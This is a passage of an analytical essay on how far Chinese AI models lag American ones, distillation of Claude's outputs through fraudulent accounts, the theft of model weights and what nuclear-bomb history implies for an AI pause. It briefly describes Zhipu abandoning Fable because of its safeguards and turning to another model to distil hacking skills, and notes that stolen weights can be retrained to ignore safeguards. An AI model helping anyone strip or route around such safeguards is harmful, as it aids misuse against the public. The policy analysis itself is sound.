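The measured gap also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train models on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so public tests may make followers look closer than they are. The post predates the latest models, but the same problem could affect any index that relies on public tests.

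The lag in months that a difference in scores represents also depends on how fast the leader is improving, so faster progress can make a rival look closer in time when it is no closer in ability. Mozilla found that the length of the tasks closed models could complete was doubling every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as its rival can (2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74). If the length doubled every four months instead, the same ratio would equal a lag of only 3.2 months.

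Something similar happened in Epoch AI's index. The gap has averaged 8 points since January, which corresponds to four months. But Anthropic gained 8 points in a little over two months, going from 166 with Claude Fable 5.1 to 174 with its successor, Fable 5.2 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026; Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026; both in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*).

All these methods count from the leader's public release. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind what American companies have built is probably longer. The public date is still the relevant one for the demonstration effect, because rivals cannot respond to a model they have not heard of.

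A model's country of origin also seems to matter more than whether a company publishes its weights. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on Raschka's measure, nearly three months further back than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot was ahead of Amazon even though, by Bogaart and colleagues' count, 72 per cent of the world's new AI compute since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

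Forecasts differ on whether the gap will shrink or grow. Mozilla found that task lengths were doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models, faster than for closed ones, and at those rates the gap would disappear in about eleven months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that it could grow to nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could also pull ahead by training models directly on feedback from their users. A rival could copy that idea as soon as it heard of it, but would still need enough users to supply the feedback.

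## AI copying by distillation and theft

DeepSeek probably did not need OpenAI's secret method to build R1, but American companies and officials say that DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have copied a great deal from American models. A developer can copy a rival by training on its model's outputs, getting documents from its employees, or stealing the model's weights. The public evidence mostly concerns outputs, although the weights would be worth far more.

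### The accusations of distillation

Just Security reports that as early as 2024, before DeepSeek released R1, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to the company taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service. When R1 came out, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI complained privately at first. In February 2026 it sent a memo to a House committee accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

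Anthropic has published most of the figures. The table draws on Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), and on the account of a June accusation in Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. An exchange is one request to Claude, Anthropic's model, and the response.

| Announced | Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
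|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million | not stated |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | not stated |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not stated |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
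| September 2026 | Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| September 2026 | Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

These are Anthropic's own counts, and the two for Alibaba overlap. Some of the growth since February may come from better detection. Not every exchange became training data. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

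Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic complains that these companies used fraudulent accounts to distil its model, Claude. It does not sell access to Claude in China.

The US government has taken Anthropic's side. In April 2026 the White House accused China-based companies of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (under its foreign name, Z.AI) in their joint advisory (2026) on the distillation of American models. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models and think the Chinese government probably knew. Later that month OpenAI also publicly accused Moonshot of distillation, according to Ruberry's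 *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

The advisory is least convincing about R1. It says DeepSeek used distilled data to train R1 and V3, which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's assurance to the referees at Nature that R1 had not learned from OpenAI's reasoning. But at least eight of the twelve American models on the agencies' list, including GPT-5, came out after R1's release in January 2025. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out at the end of September 2025, after the period from late 2024 to mid-2025 when the agencies say this copying took place. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, since DeepSeek updated both during 2025, but in that case the list is poor evidence about the original R1.

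China's embassy in Washington called the White House's claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusations when TechInformed covered them. Alibaba had not responded to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". His argument defends distillation but not the use of fraudulent accounts. In September Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors and training on them.

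### What outputs convey and what they leave out

In its original, technical sense, distillation means training one model to match the probabilities that another assigns to each possible next word. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that companies selling access to their models do not reveal enough information to do this. A rival instead has to collect the text a model writes and train its own model to write similar text.

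A model can still learn a lot from that text, which may contain a worked solution to a hard problem or a record of how another model found and fixed a fault in a large program. Anthropic says DeepSeek also had Claude grade responses. Such grades can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. A model's reasoning is especially valuable to copy, which is one reason American companies hide or summarise it. Anthropic says several Chinese companies obtained some of Claude's reasoning anyway.

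A model's outputs do not contain its weights, training data or method. They also cannot replace reinforcement learning, because the model being trained has to learn from its own attempts, and producing those attempts takes most of the compute. A company that distils Claude still needs the chips, software and engineers to run reinforcement learning itself.

DeepSeek tested distillation by training several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models on R1's outputs. In the results listed by Epoch AI, R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the 2024 AIME problems, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 per cent. DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning alone, and it scored 47 per cent. Copying a stronger model therefore worked much better than reinforcement learning for a model of that size. But the distilled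 models learned from R1's complete reasoning, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not normally let rivals see their models' complete reasoning.

Results also vary with the teacher. Interconnects notes that researchers have often seen a student get worse after training on a particular model's outputs, for reasons they did not expect. A student can also outperform its teacher. Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was once better than its larger Opus, and Interconnects attributes this largely to good distillation from internal versions of Opus.

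Chinese companies have also used Claude as a research assistant. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used it to help build training environments and study new model architectures, and Zhipu used it to write training tasks and filter data. The bomb programmes had no equivalent. Kurchatov could find an answer in Fuchs's papers only if Fuchs had already written it down, whereas Claude can work on a problem that nobody at Anthropic has considered.

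### How much of Chinese progress distillation explains

Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, as saying that theft by distillation is "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress. Anthropic says the advances depend on it "in significant part". Chan told Congress in April 2026 that the campaigns "do not fully explain" the progress, because distillation can improve a model only so far and Chinese laboratories have published real innovations. These statements are compatible, but the agencies' "critical core" is a stronger claim. Interconnects disagrees with it and doubts that distillation is a crucial factor even in the later stages of training, where it helps most.

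In February, when the known numbers were much smaller, Interconnects considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible but estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. By comparison, the worked examples used to train Olmo 3, an open American model, came to 20 billion tokens. At the same number of tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens.

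That figure may be far too high, since the agencies report only "billions of tokens" for all six companies together. But even at 1,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba would have had about 150 billion tokens, and Epoch AI says about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. Alibaba had plenty of text to copy, so more exchanges would not necessarily have made its models much better.

The timing gives the sceptics some support. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, traces the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's index. By its approximate readings, the gap fell from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by that November. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", so China did most of its catching up before the documented copying and fell back somewhat during it. However, earlier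 copying could have escaped notice, and the gap might have grown more without distillation. SCSP also warns that test scores cannot be used to separate home-grown progress from copied progress.

Anthropic reports that the Chinese company Zhipu set out to distil the hacking skills of American models before releasing GLM-5.3. Zhipu tried Anthropic's Fable first, gave up because of its safeguards, and turned to another American company's top model. GLM-5.3 became the best open-weight model at cybersecurity but was still six to seven months behind, a longer lag than the average for Chinese models. Distillation evidently did not close the gap, but it is impossible to tell from one case whether it would have done so without Fable's safeguards.

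Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many months distillation saves. The agencies say it makes development "significantly shorter", and Anthropic says it takes "a fraction of the time", but neither gives a number. Interconnects doubts that anyone could easily measure how much distillation changes the lag.

The closest thing to an estimate is in compute. Epoch AI considered a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute and guessed that distillation would narrow the gap several times over without closing it. It had three main pieces of evidence:

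- Training on R1's outputs had saved the Qwen models several times the compute on a science test, and hundreds of times or more on a mathematics test.
- Olmo 3 had beaten open models of its size using a sixth of the training text, though distillation was only one of the reasons.
- People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to its much smaller version, GPT-5-mini, only 56 per cent of the time.

Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy, and the three comparisons measure different kinds of saving.

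A saving in compute can be converted into time if one knows how fast the laboratory's compute is growing:

*years saved = log(efficiency gain) ÷ log(yearly growth in compute)*

Suppose that distillation makes a laboratory's compute three times as effective. This would save the laboratory a year if its compute triples every year, or six months if its compute grows ninefold every year. These growth rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that a lack of compute is holding the laboratory back. A laboratory that is mainly short of experienced engineers would save less time.

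Distillation can begin quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and K3's weights in July, so Moonshot can only have added this data late in K3's training.

### Linwei Ding and the secrets people carry

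In the clearest proven case of AI espionage, which did not involve model outputs, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets on 29 January 2026. The jury took three hours to decide, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

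Ding joined Google in 2019. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* reports that between May 2022 and April 2023 he removed more than 2,000 pages of confidential information, which prosecutors said he uploaded to a personal account. The documents covered AI chips and supercomputing. Ding wanted to start a company in China and told investors there that he could build a world-class supercomputer, according to ITPro's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage*.

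Ding's conviction does not show that any Chinese company gained from the theft. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* says that Ding stole the secrets "for the benefit of" China, but prosecutors in an economic espionage case have to prove only that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, not that it did. No chip or model built from the stolen papers seems to have been publicly identified, and nobody appears to have estimated how many months of work they could have saved.

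Ding's papers were more like the plans of the Oak Ridge plant that Russell McNutt gave the Soviet Union than like Fuchs's description of the bomb. They concerned the machinery for training models, and Chinese AI companies are shorter of compute than of anything else. But a start-up with Google's designs would still have needed a factory able to make advanced chips. Ding was also still looking for investors, whereas Fuchs's material went to Khariton's group, which was already working on a bomb.

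A stolen training method might be more useful, but it can't save more time than the follower would need to work it out. OpenAI's method could have saved DeepSeek at most the 130 days it took to match o1, and probably much less, because DeepSeek also had to wait for its base model. In another example, from Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. The followers succeeded in both examples, however, and a method that rivals failed to work out would be more valuable to steal.

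Researchers also carry know-how when they change jobs, usually legally. Epoch AI notes that this benefits both sides and that American companies may gain more from it. Most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay, and early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

### Stolen weights

Stolen weights are a finished product, but the Soviet Union had to build an industry before it could use Fuchs's sketches. A thief with only suitable chips and ordinary engineering skill could run the model, possibly within days. Running one copy takes a tiny share of the chips needed to train the model, though serving millions of users takes many more. The owner still has the original and may not notice the theft.

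Someone who stole a model's weights would also get much of what is missing from its outputs. They could read its full reasoning, see the probabilities it assigns to each word and retrain it to ignore its safeguards. They could also use it for research without the risk of the owner banning their accounts. But they could not train its successor without the training data and method, which the weights don't include.

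There seems to be no published estimate of how many months stolen weights would save, but the measured lag allows a rough one. If Chinese models are four months behind, stealing the best American model on the day of its release would give a Chinese company that level of ability about four months early. Stealing an unreleased model would save more time. The benefit would shrink as American companies released better models, unless the thief stole those too or used the first one to speed up its own research. A stolen bomb design keeps its value much longer, because a bomb remains useful after a rival builds a better one.

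The best-known study of the theft of model weights is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues. It identified 38 ways to attack a developer and defined five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand the most capable states. It concluded that reaching this level would require much more investment over several years, and recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few tightly controlled systems and letting fewer people access the weights.

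A year later Anthropic tightened its security for Claude Opus 4, but said the new standard did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted the company. Developers do not publish the details of their defences, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much has changed since.

Attackers have improved. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes criminals who used AI to break into companies and took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider. The weights of R1 would take up less space than that. A leading AI laboratory should be much better protected than that company was, but a state would have more skill and patience than the criminals, and could recruit one of the laboratory's employees.

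Model weights are in one way harder to guard than plutonium, because an AI company has to keep copies of them in every data centre that serves its customers. The company earns money from a model only while the model is running, whereas a government can keep its plutonium locked in a vault until it needs it.

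## What the bomb cases imply for an AI pause

Rivals can copy or steal only what the leader has already made. If American companies stopped training better models, Chinese companies would eventually run out of new things to take. *America First*, an essay from the weeks after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, points out a tension between the claim that Chinese companies depend on American models and the common objection that they would overtake if American progress slowed. Some people make both claims, but both could be true only if Chinese companies' own research could quickly replace what they now take.

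### What earlier writers took from the bomb

In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) treats the fact that a bomb could work as one of the most important secrets of the war. He compares governments before Hiroshima to bidders in an auction where everyone pays, even those who bid too little to win anything. Nobody knew how much investment would be enough, so most governments invested cautiously.

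A follower sometimes needs to learn only that something can be done. In one of Ord's examples, Soviet physicists wrongly concluded in 1940 that a reactor could not run on natural uranium. In 1943 spies reported that the Americans and British were working on natural-uranium reactors, and the Soviet physicists found their mistake almost immediately.

Ord estimates that spying sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, and that the main ideas of the American and British programmes reached Moscow between two months and two years after each breakthrough. He argues that if AI companies leak at a similar rate, they can't put off safety research until they have built a very powerful system, because rivals would be close behind by then.

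How much spying matters for AI depends on where progress comes from. A spy can carry a simple idea out of a laboratory far more easily than the ability to build and run an industry. Theft could therefore close a gap quickly if AI advances through a few abstract ideas, but it would help much less if AI advances mainly because companies apply known methods with more compute. Ord similarly distinguishes "insight" from "grind". By cost, the Manhattan Project was mostly grind, since scientific work took only about 8 per cent of the budget. But Ord warns that this share understates the value of insight, because no government could have hired many more great physicists in time.

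Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that stolen training methods would be worth more to China than a tenfold increase in chips. Without them, he thought, Chinese companies would get stuck when they ran out of text to train on. He named reinforcement learning as one likely way past that obstacle. DeepSeek published its own version of the method in January 2025, probably without needing OpenAI's, which is evidence against his prediction. Events have not yet tested his worst scenario, in which China steals the weights of a model that can do AI research by itself and the American lead vanishes.

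Aschenbrenner's main historical example is weaker than he suggests. In 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite would work in a reactor, and the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. A German physicist then measured graphite incorrectly, and the German project turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner says doomed it. But Ord notes that Soviet physicists published the correct result in an American journal in 1940, and that the countries that needed it seem not to have noticed. Fermi's silence therefore cannot have kept the answer from Germany.

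Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) are warier of secrecy in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, which studies the failed attempts between 1944 and 1951 to put atomic energy under international control. From November 1945 General Groves usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he believed he could monopolise the world's uranium. He kept that reason secret, so few people could challenge it. The project's secrecy rules had already hindered Vannevar Bush and others who knew enough to disagree. President Truman therefore expected a long monopoly, but it lasted only four years. News of Soviet spies in February 1946 also reduced American support for an agreement with Moscow, so espionage could make a joint pause harder to negotiate even if it saved the rival no time.

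*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and collects the usual objections to the whole comparison. Critics say that AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies build most of it, software is hard to detect, and experts disagree about the dangers. Hatz replies that people can learn even where the comparison fails, by finding out why a nuclear policy would not work for AI. This is a fair defence of studying the history, but it gives less support to using that history for forecasts.

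### The argument that a pause would stall rivals

*America First* makes this argument tentatively and admits that it is speculation. It needs three premises:

1. Chinese companies advance mainly by using American secrets or the outputs of American models.
2. A pause would cut off the supply.
3. Chinese companies could not replace it with their own research before the pause ended.

The Soviet bomb gives the first premise only limited support. Kurchatov's project copied its first bomb from the Americans, but this does not show that it depended on them completely. The most plausible estimate is that espionage brought the test forward by one to two years, and Khariton's group had a better design of its own by 1951.

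The evidence from AI is no clearer, since nobody has published a figure for how many months distillation saves. *America First* proposes measuring what share of each new foreign model's ability comes from American models, which would largely settle the question. The timing of one release offers a hint. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Chinese model GLM-5.2 drew attention for matching models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks by itself. Opus 4.8 had been out for less than a month, so GLM-5.2's developer must have done much of the work before it could copy that model.

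The second premise fails in the short run. Fuchs left Los Alamos in June 1946, but his report of spring 1948 still persuaded Stalin to expand work on the hydrogen bomb. American AI companies would also enter a pause with unreleased methods and models. Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. Spies could keep stealing these for months. If the pause covered only training, companies would also keep selling their existing models, and rivals could keep collecting the outputs.

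China's bomb is the best test of the third premise, because the Soviet Union cut off the supply in 1960. This slowed the programme but did not stop it, since China already had trained physicists and most of an enrichment plant. A cut-off in 1955 would have done far more damage. Today's Chinese AI companies are in a similar position to China in 1960, with experienced researchers, working models and many chips.

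The bomb cases suggest that Chinese companies would keep improving their models for some time after American ones stopped. They are much weaker evidence of how long that would last. Chinese physicists in 1960 knew that a bomb would work because four countries, most recently France, had exploded one. A Chinese AI company would have no such proof that a model more capable than any in existence could be built.

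### The argument that a pause would let rivals pass

The opposing argument needs four premises:

1. A rival needs only to know that something can be done, and existing American models have already shown it.
2. The rival has the people and the compute to do the rest.
3. Having drawn level, it would keep advancing with nobody to follow.
4. Its government would not make it stop.

Knowing that a technology works is enough only for a follower that can already do nearly everything else needed to build it. Most of the bomb programmes that Hymans counts as starting after 1970 had not succeeded by 2013, although all of them began with the knowledge that a bomb worked. Libya failed even with blueprints and equipment. DeepSeek already had most of the necessary abilities when OpenAI announced o1, and several Chinese companies have since come close enough to the frontier to suggest that they do too.

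The third premise matters most, and history is least helpful in judging it. Before anyone had shown that a bomb would work, wartime Germany gave up on building one, while the United States went ahead, largely out of fear of Germany. Whether a country keeps pursuing an unproven technology seems to depend as much on what its leaders expect and fear as on its scientists. An American pause might reassure Chinese leaders that they could slow down too, or persuade them that they had a rare chance to lead.

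Followers have sometimes moved ahead. The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile in August 1957, fifteen months before the first successful American test. But the United States had not paused, and Ord dates its finished weapon to 1959 and the Soviet one to 1960. The hydrogen bomb is a more mixed example. Soviet and Chinese physicists most likely found the two-stage principle themselves, after years of work on unsuccessful designs, but they already knew that the Americans had made some kind of very large bomb work.

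On the fourth premise, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that Beijing wants international limits on AI because it intends to cheat while American companies obey the law. The institute compares this with Soviet behaviour over nuclear arms control. The Soviet Union did cheat on the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, partly because it assumed that the United States was cheating too, although President Nixon had closed the American programme. That history justifies inspections, but it doesn't show what the Chinese government intends.

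A rival might also refuse to join. Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. According to one of the studies that Hatz reviews, it did so because the plan seemed designed to preserve American dominance. A joint pause that kept Chinese companies several months behind would invite the same objection. They would have more reason to accept a pause that began after they had caught up, but by then American companies would have lost the lead that seemed to let them pause without falling behind.

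### An 18-month pause with a rival eight months behind

The two arguments differ mainly over what happens after the rival catches up, which could be well before a pause ends. For example, if American companies stop training better models for 18 months and a rival eight months behind keeps moving at its previous speed, the rival reaches the old American frontier in month 8, with ten months of the pause remaining.

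*rival's lead at the end = pace beyond the old frontier × (length of the pause − time taken to reach that frontier)*

Pace here means speed relative to American progress before the pause, and a five-month lead means the progress American companies used to make in five months. The table also shows a rival that closes the gap at half speed, perhaps because it has fewer new American outputs to learn from, and catches up only in month 16.

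| Rival's pace beyond the old frontier | If it arrives in month 8 | If it arrives in month 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | level | level |
| Half | 5 months ahead | 1 month ahead |
| Full | 10 months ahead | 2 months ahead |

The length of the pause matters as much as the rival's pace. If American companies stopped for only six months, the same rival would still be two months behind when they resumed, even if it worked at full speed throughout. A leader that pauses for less time than the rival's lag loses some or all of its lead but does not fall behind.

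Eight months is longer than the two to seven months by which most measures put Chinese models behind, but those measures count back to when American models had the same ability. The relevant lag for a pause is the time the rival will take to reach the present American frontier. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) calculates both lags, using Epoch AI's index. In July 2026 Kimi K3 was between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind by the backward-looking measure. But the analysis projected that Moonshot and Zhipu would need 8.6 and 8.8 months respectively to match Mythos Preview, counting from its announcement in April.

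The two figures differ because Mythos Preview had jumped well ahead of earlier models and because the forward figure is a forecast, which may have been slightly too high. On Artificial Analysis's index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 when Kimi's weights were released in November, and Epoch AI's index rates Fable 5 and Mythos Preview about equally. Together, these scores suggest that Kimi had caught up with Mythos Preview about seven months after Mythos Preview appeared. But this comparison mixes two indexes, and according to the article, Artificial Analysis's index is a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general ability.

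We can learn a good deal from the bomb cases about the first eight months of this example, when the rival is working towards something that already exists, as every bomb programme after 1945 was. A capable follower that loses outside help usually gets there, but more slowly than it would have with help. It is debatable whether the rival would take eight months or 16, but we can use several past programmes to inform the estimate.

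The bomb cases provide very little evidence about the next ten months. No nuclear leader ever stopped while a rival caught up, so nobody has seen what a follower does after passing a leader that has halted. Scattered examples such as the Soviet missile show that a follower can pass the leader, but they give no reason to choose five months over zero or ten. Within each column of the table, all the difference between the outcomes comes from those ten months.

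The example also covers only the pause itself. If American companies were behind when it ended, they would have the advantages of followers. They could see what their rival had achieved, read what it had published and, if it released its weights, use its models. They would probably also have much more compute than followers normally do. The United States recovered quickly from the Soviet missile test under similar conditions. A rival's ten-month lead might therefore be brief, but even a short period in second place could do harm if a model available then were dangerous enough.

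### Where AI differs from the bomb

Stalin's project spent four years building a bomb like the one the United States tested in 1945, and that design was still a formidable weapon in 1949. An AI company that took four years to match today's best model would have something close to worthless, because its competitors would have much better models by then. A pause by American companies would remove this difference for a while by giving their rival a fixed target, which would make the bomb a better analogy for AI catch-up than it is during normal competition.

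The difference would return as soon as the rival caught up. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off, because a country that can strike back after any attack gains little from more bombs. They see no obvious point at which the value of AI would level off. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* also argues that AI has no clear finish line, but presents this as reassuring, since rivals can keep replicating each other's advances and no lead need be final. It notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years.

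Stolen weights would also be worth more during a pause, because the owner would not be releasing better models and the stolen one would stay at the frontier until the pause ended. Copying the file costs almost nothing, whereas the Soviet Union had to make its own plutonium even with stolen bomb designs. In the worked example, a rival that stole the best American model on the first day would have a frontier model eight months early, but it would still have to learn how to train a better one.

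AI companies also demonstrate their progress every few weeks, because they have to sell it. Hiroshima showed other governments once that a bomb was possible, whereas competitors can examine in detail what a commercial model can do for as long as it is on sale. A halt to training would end new demonstrations, but rivals would still know what they had already seen. A company could keep a breakthrough from having a demonstration effect only by stopping before release, much as some Manhattan Project scientists wanted to keep the bomb secret by never exploding one.

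Even keeping quiet might not work, because silence can be informative, as Flerov found when papers on fission disappeared from Western journals. In 1945 the American government removed a sentence about a problem with reactors from the second edition of the Smyth Report. Ord writes that Soviet readers compared the two editions and realized from the missing sentence that the problem was important. If American companies halted suddenly after an internal test, their rivals would want to know what the model had done.

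The biggest difference is that AI can speed up AI research, while a bomb doesn't help build the next one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* reports that Kimi K3 was already level with the best American model at writing the low-level code that makes chips run efficiently. Faster code lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. Once the rival in the example had a frontier model in month 8, it could use that model to help build a successor, and could then move faster than full pace. At one and a half times the old American pace, it would end the pause 15 months ahead.

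The possibility that AI will start improving itself makes both sides of the argument less certain. It makes a long pause riskier for the leader if the rival does not join in. It is also a main reason for wanting a pause, since people who fear that this will happen faster than anyone can supervise want time to prepare.

American leaders might not know when the rival had caught up. In 1949, aircraft fitted with paper filters picked up radioactive dust from the Soviet test within days, and even then some senior officials refused to believe it. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute argues that nobody will have an equivalent of those filters for very advanced AI. A company can keep its best model to itself, and people may disagree for some time about whether a threshold has been crossed.

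Governments have both underestimated and overestimated their rivals. Groves thought the Soviet Union would take much longer to build a bomb than it did. In the late 1950s American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by about 1960, but in 1961 it found only four. The first mistake left Washington unprepared, and the second pushed it into a missile race in which the Soviet Union was barely competing. American leaders could make either mistake about China during an AI pause. They could continue the pause too long because they wrongly thought Chinese companies had stalled, or end it too early because they wrongly thought those companies were ahead.

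### Compute and uranium

If a pause left Chinese companies to make advances on their own, their pace would depend heavily on compute. The American attempt to deny them chips resembles Groves's attempt to deny the Soviet Union uranium. Groves's attempt slowed Kurchatov's project only at first, and Ord judges that low-grade uranium is too common for any such control to last.

Chips are harder to replace than uranium ore, which a country can find by prospecting. Making them requires some of the most complicated machinery in the world, which few companies can supply. In this respect chips are more like the enrichment plant at Lanzhou than like ore. The United States restricts exports of both chips and the means of making them. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* credits the Biden and Trump administrations with restricting exports of the extreme-ultraviolet equipment needed for the most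 advanced chips, and Asia Society describes a steady tightening of controls that came to include mid-range chips for data centres.

Both embargoes have had exceptions for inferior goods. During the war the Soviet Union openly asked the United States for uranium, and Washington sent some but made sure it was impure. Nvidia likewise designed the H800 as a slower version of its best chip that it could legally sell to China, and the H800 was still good enough for DeepSeek to train R1 on.

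Smuggling is another leak, and tilmanr and Schaeffer count smuggled chips among the American contributions to Chinese AI. According to a study of compute controls cited by Hatz, chips are harder to detect than uranium, in part because they don't give off radiation. The same study found no nuclear parallel to the release of a model's weights, which lets anyone with enough chips to run the model use it without the far larger number needed to train it. Still, large data centres are easier to find than software, and according to another study in Hatz's review, inspectors could check an AI agreement about as well as they have checked nuclear ones if they concentrated on chips.

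Analysts disagree about how well the controls work. Asia Society argues that they have failed to preserve the American lead in models, because the lead shrank from 12–14 months to two or three as the rules got stricter. Two or three months is at the low end of current estimates. Nobody knows how large the gap would be without controls, either, and Chinese companies might have caught up completely. Many estimates of the years saved by espionage have the same weakness.

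Controls on chips also achieve less, and can fail, if methods for managing with fewer chips leak out. Aschenbrenner guessed in 2024 that export controls roughly tripled what Chinese companies paid for compute, and complained that American laboratories were giving away methods worth just as much. Similarly, the plutonium design stolen in the 1940s was so valuable to the Soviet Union partly because it suited a country short of good uranium.

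Compute is the best available clue to how fast the rival would advance after catching up. By Parrack's estimate, the United States has about nine times as much compute as China, but Chinese models have been improving about as fast as American ones. Chinese companies must therefore be using much less compute for each advance. They can do this partly because of efficient engineering, which they would keep during a pause. The rest of the reduction comes from following American companies, since they can see which approaches work and train on the outputs of American models. They would lose that advantage once they caught up.

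Suppose that efficient engineering cuts the compute needed for each advance to a third, and that following the leader cuts it to a third again, together offsetting the ninefold difference in compute. After drawing level, the rival would keep only the first reduction. If its pace is proportional to the compute it can use, it would slow to a third of the old American pace and get a little over three months ahead in ten months. The split between the two reductions is invented, and research does not speed up exactly in line with compute. American companies also use much of their compute to serve customers. But some slowdown seems likely unless AI is by then doing much of the research, so a pace somewhere between a complete stall and full speed looks more likely than either.

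Compute also limits what a rival could do with a lead. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese models may match American ones in quality, but that American companies can run far more copies of theirs. The Soviet Union was in a comparable position at the end of 1949, when it had a proven bomb but far less plutonium than the United States.

### What a few months might be worth

The Korean War is a reason to take a lead of five or ten months seriously, even though it is short compared with the four years of the American monopoly. Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev think the Soviet bomb helped persuade Stalin to back the North Korean invasion of 1950, which he had earlier refused to do for fear of the Americans. If espionage brought the Soviet test forward by even one year, it gave him a tested bomb in time for that decision.

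It is plausible, but hard to prove, that the Soviet atomic test made Stalin more willing to approve the invasion of South Korea. Gordin writes that Stalin did not consider atomic bombs especially important in themselves, though he understood how much they mattered to the Americans. The last American combat troops left South Korea in June 1949, and the communists won the Chinese civil war that autumn. Either event could have made an invasion look safer, and Stalin might have approved it without a bomb. At most, we can say that the test removed one of his reasons for refusing.

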